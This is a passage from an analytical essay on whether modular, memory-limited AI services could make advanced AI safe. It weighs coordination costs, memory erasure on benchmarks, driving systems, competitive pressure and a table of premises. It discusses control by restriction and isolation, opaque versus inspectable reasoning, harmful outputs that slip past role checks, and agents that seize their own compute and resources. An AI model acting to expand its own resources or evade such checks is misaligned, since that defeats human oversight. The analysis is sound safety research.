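| Business tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

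Financial analysis improved because agents could study company filings, news and business operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A coordinated group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, then spent much of its budget on messages about information that any one agent could easily have obtained.

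The influenza task resembles the Minecraft case because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Several agents would help the research assistant more if the user asked it to compare ten papers. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. If this holds for newer models, the benefit of dividing work will shrink as models improve.

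A central coordinator limited the damage from errors. By a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. The study's statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

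The agents in this study were copies of general models, so it measures the drawbacks of dividing work but not those of restricting the parts. Isolation adds further drawbacks. IsolateGPT was slower than an assistant without isolation, and FIDES completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

The number of agents also matters. On application-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination outweighed the benefits of adding more. The total number of tokens, which is what a company pays for, kept rising.

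Erasing a model's memory can also lower its performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3 percent when OpenAI ran the test itself, kept the reasoning and condensed older context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own. News reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, but TNW points out that the two scores come from different harnesses.

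These results don't rule out stateless services, because the effect of erasing memory depends on where a task ends. If a whole game counts as one task, the service can keep its reasoning until the game is over and then erase it. But long research projects have no natural end, and erasure protects people less the longer a service keeps its memory. Designers can also choose the form of memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. A person or a program could inspect these notes, but the reasoning state that the adapter preserves is opaque to outsiders. Astra scored 37 points lower with the notes than with the preserved reasoning state, and at a higher cost.

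Driving may not benefit from separate modules. Drexler himself says that a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving, a task that one person does by making fast decisions. The traditional design has one module that detects objects, another that predicts their movements and a third that plans the car's path. Each interface can lose useful information. For example, the detection module might report that a pedestrian is 12 metres away and standing still, but omit that she is looking at her phone.

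Evidence from 2023 is mixed. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues kept separate modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but trained them together to improve the final plan. The resulting system planned better paths than earlier ones. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues found that a simple planner with fixed rules did better than learned planners in simulations where the car's decisions affected what happened next. Neither study tested a car on the road, and both are too old to settle which design is ahead in 2026. The first result suggests a compromise in which the parts keep their interfaces but are trained together.

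Even a small loss could matter under competition. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued against restricting AI to "tools" that only give people information. He gave two reasons why agents, which act for themselves, would outcompete tools. They act faster and better than a person who has to approve every step. They can also use their skill at choosing actions to improve their own thinking, by choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. The second reason is more serious for modular systems, because a fixed scheduler takes these choices away from the parts.

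Drexler answers that self-modifying agents would offer little that a full range of services could not, so people would have little reason to build them. He also regards human guidance as part of what makes a product useful. This argument is convincing for a company that has to answer for its mistakes, such as a drug developer. It is less convincing for someone who wants an AI to make money by any available means with almost no supervision, because that person would see the lack of restrictions as an advantage.

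The most severe form of this objection concerns conflict. Let *b* be the factor by which an unrestricted system gets more done than a restricted one with the same resources. To keep up, people with restricted systems need *b* times their rivals' resources, or *b*/(1 + *b*) of the total. With *b* = 1.5, they need 60 percent of all the computing power, and with *b* = 10, they need 91 percent. A supporter of stateless services has guessed that *b* is below 2, reasoning that most improvements in machines bring diminishing returns, but nobody has measured it. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that *b* varies by task, since dividing the work raised performance in financial analysis and lowered it in planning.

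### Which premises each side needs

Supporters need all four premises to show that a modular AGI would be safe. A company that just wants to keep virology knowledge from uncleared users needs only the second premise to hold for that subject, at an acceptable cost. It doesn't have to settle whether narrow parts would ever add up to an AGI.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, but critics can't consistently raise every objection at once. Someone who argues that limited parts will never be generally competent can't also warn that the same parts would form a dangerous AGI. The objection to the third premise depends least on the others. It applies even if every part is narrow and well isolated, because it concerns what the system rewards and stores. It also has the least experimental evidence for or against it.

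| Premise | What supporters need | What critics need | What the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited parts add up | Narrow parts that together handle unfamiliar work | A task that requires at least one general part | Small models with separately trained experts; leading general models in 2026 |
| 2. Parts stay limited in ability | A way to remove general abilities as well as subjects | A useful part that can't do its job without general ability | Networks of up to 5 billion parameters, tested on single subjects |
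| 2. Parts stay limited in role | Restrictions that hold, and critics with different weaknesses | A harmful output that fits the role and passes the checks | Present-day agents on benchmark tasks |
| 3. No new aims | Control over selection and memory outside the parts | One harmful tendency that arises from the arrangement | Comparisons with organizations, and simple calculations |
| 4. Bearable cost | Tasks that divide well, or users who accept the loss | Rivals who gain more than the restricted side can make up | Models from 2025 on six benchmarks; game scores from 2026; driving experiments from 2023 |
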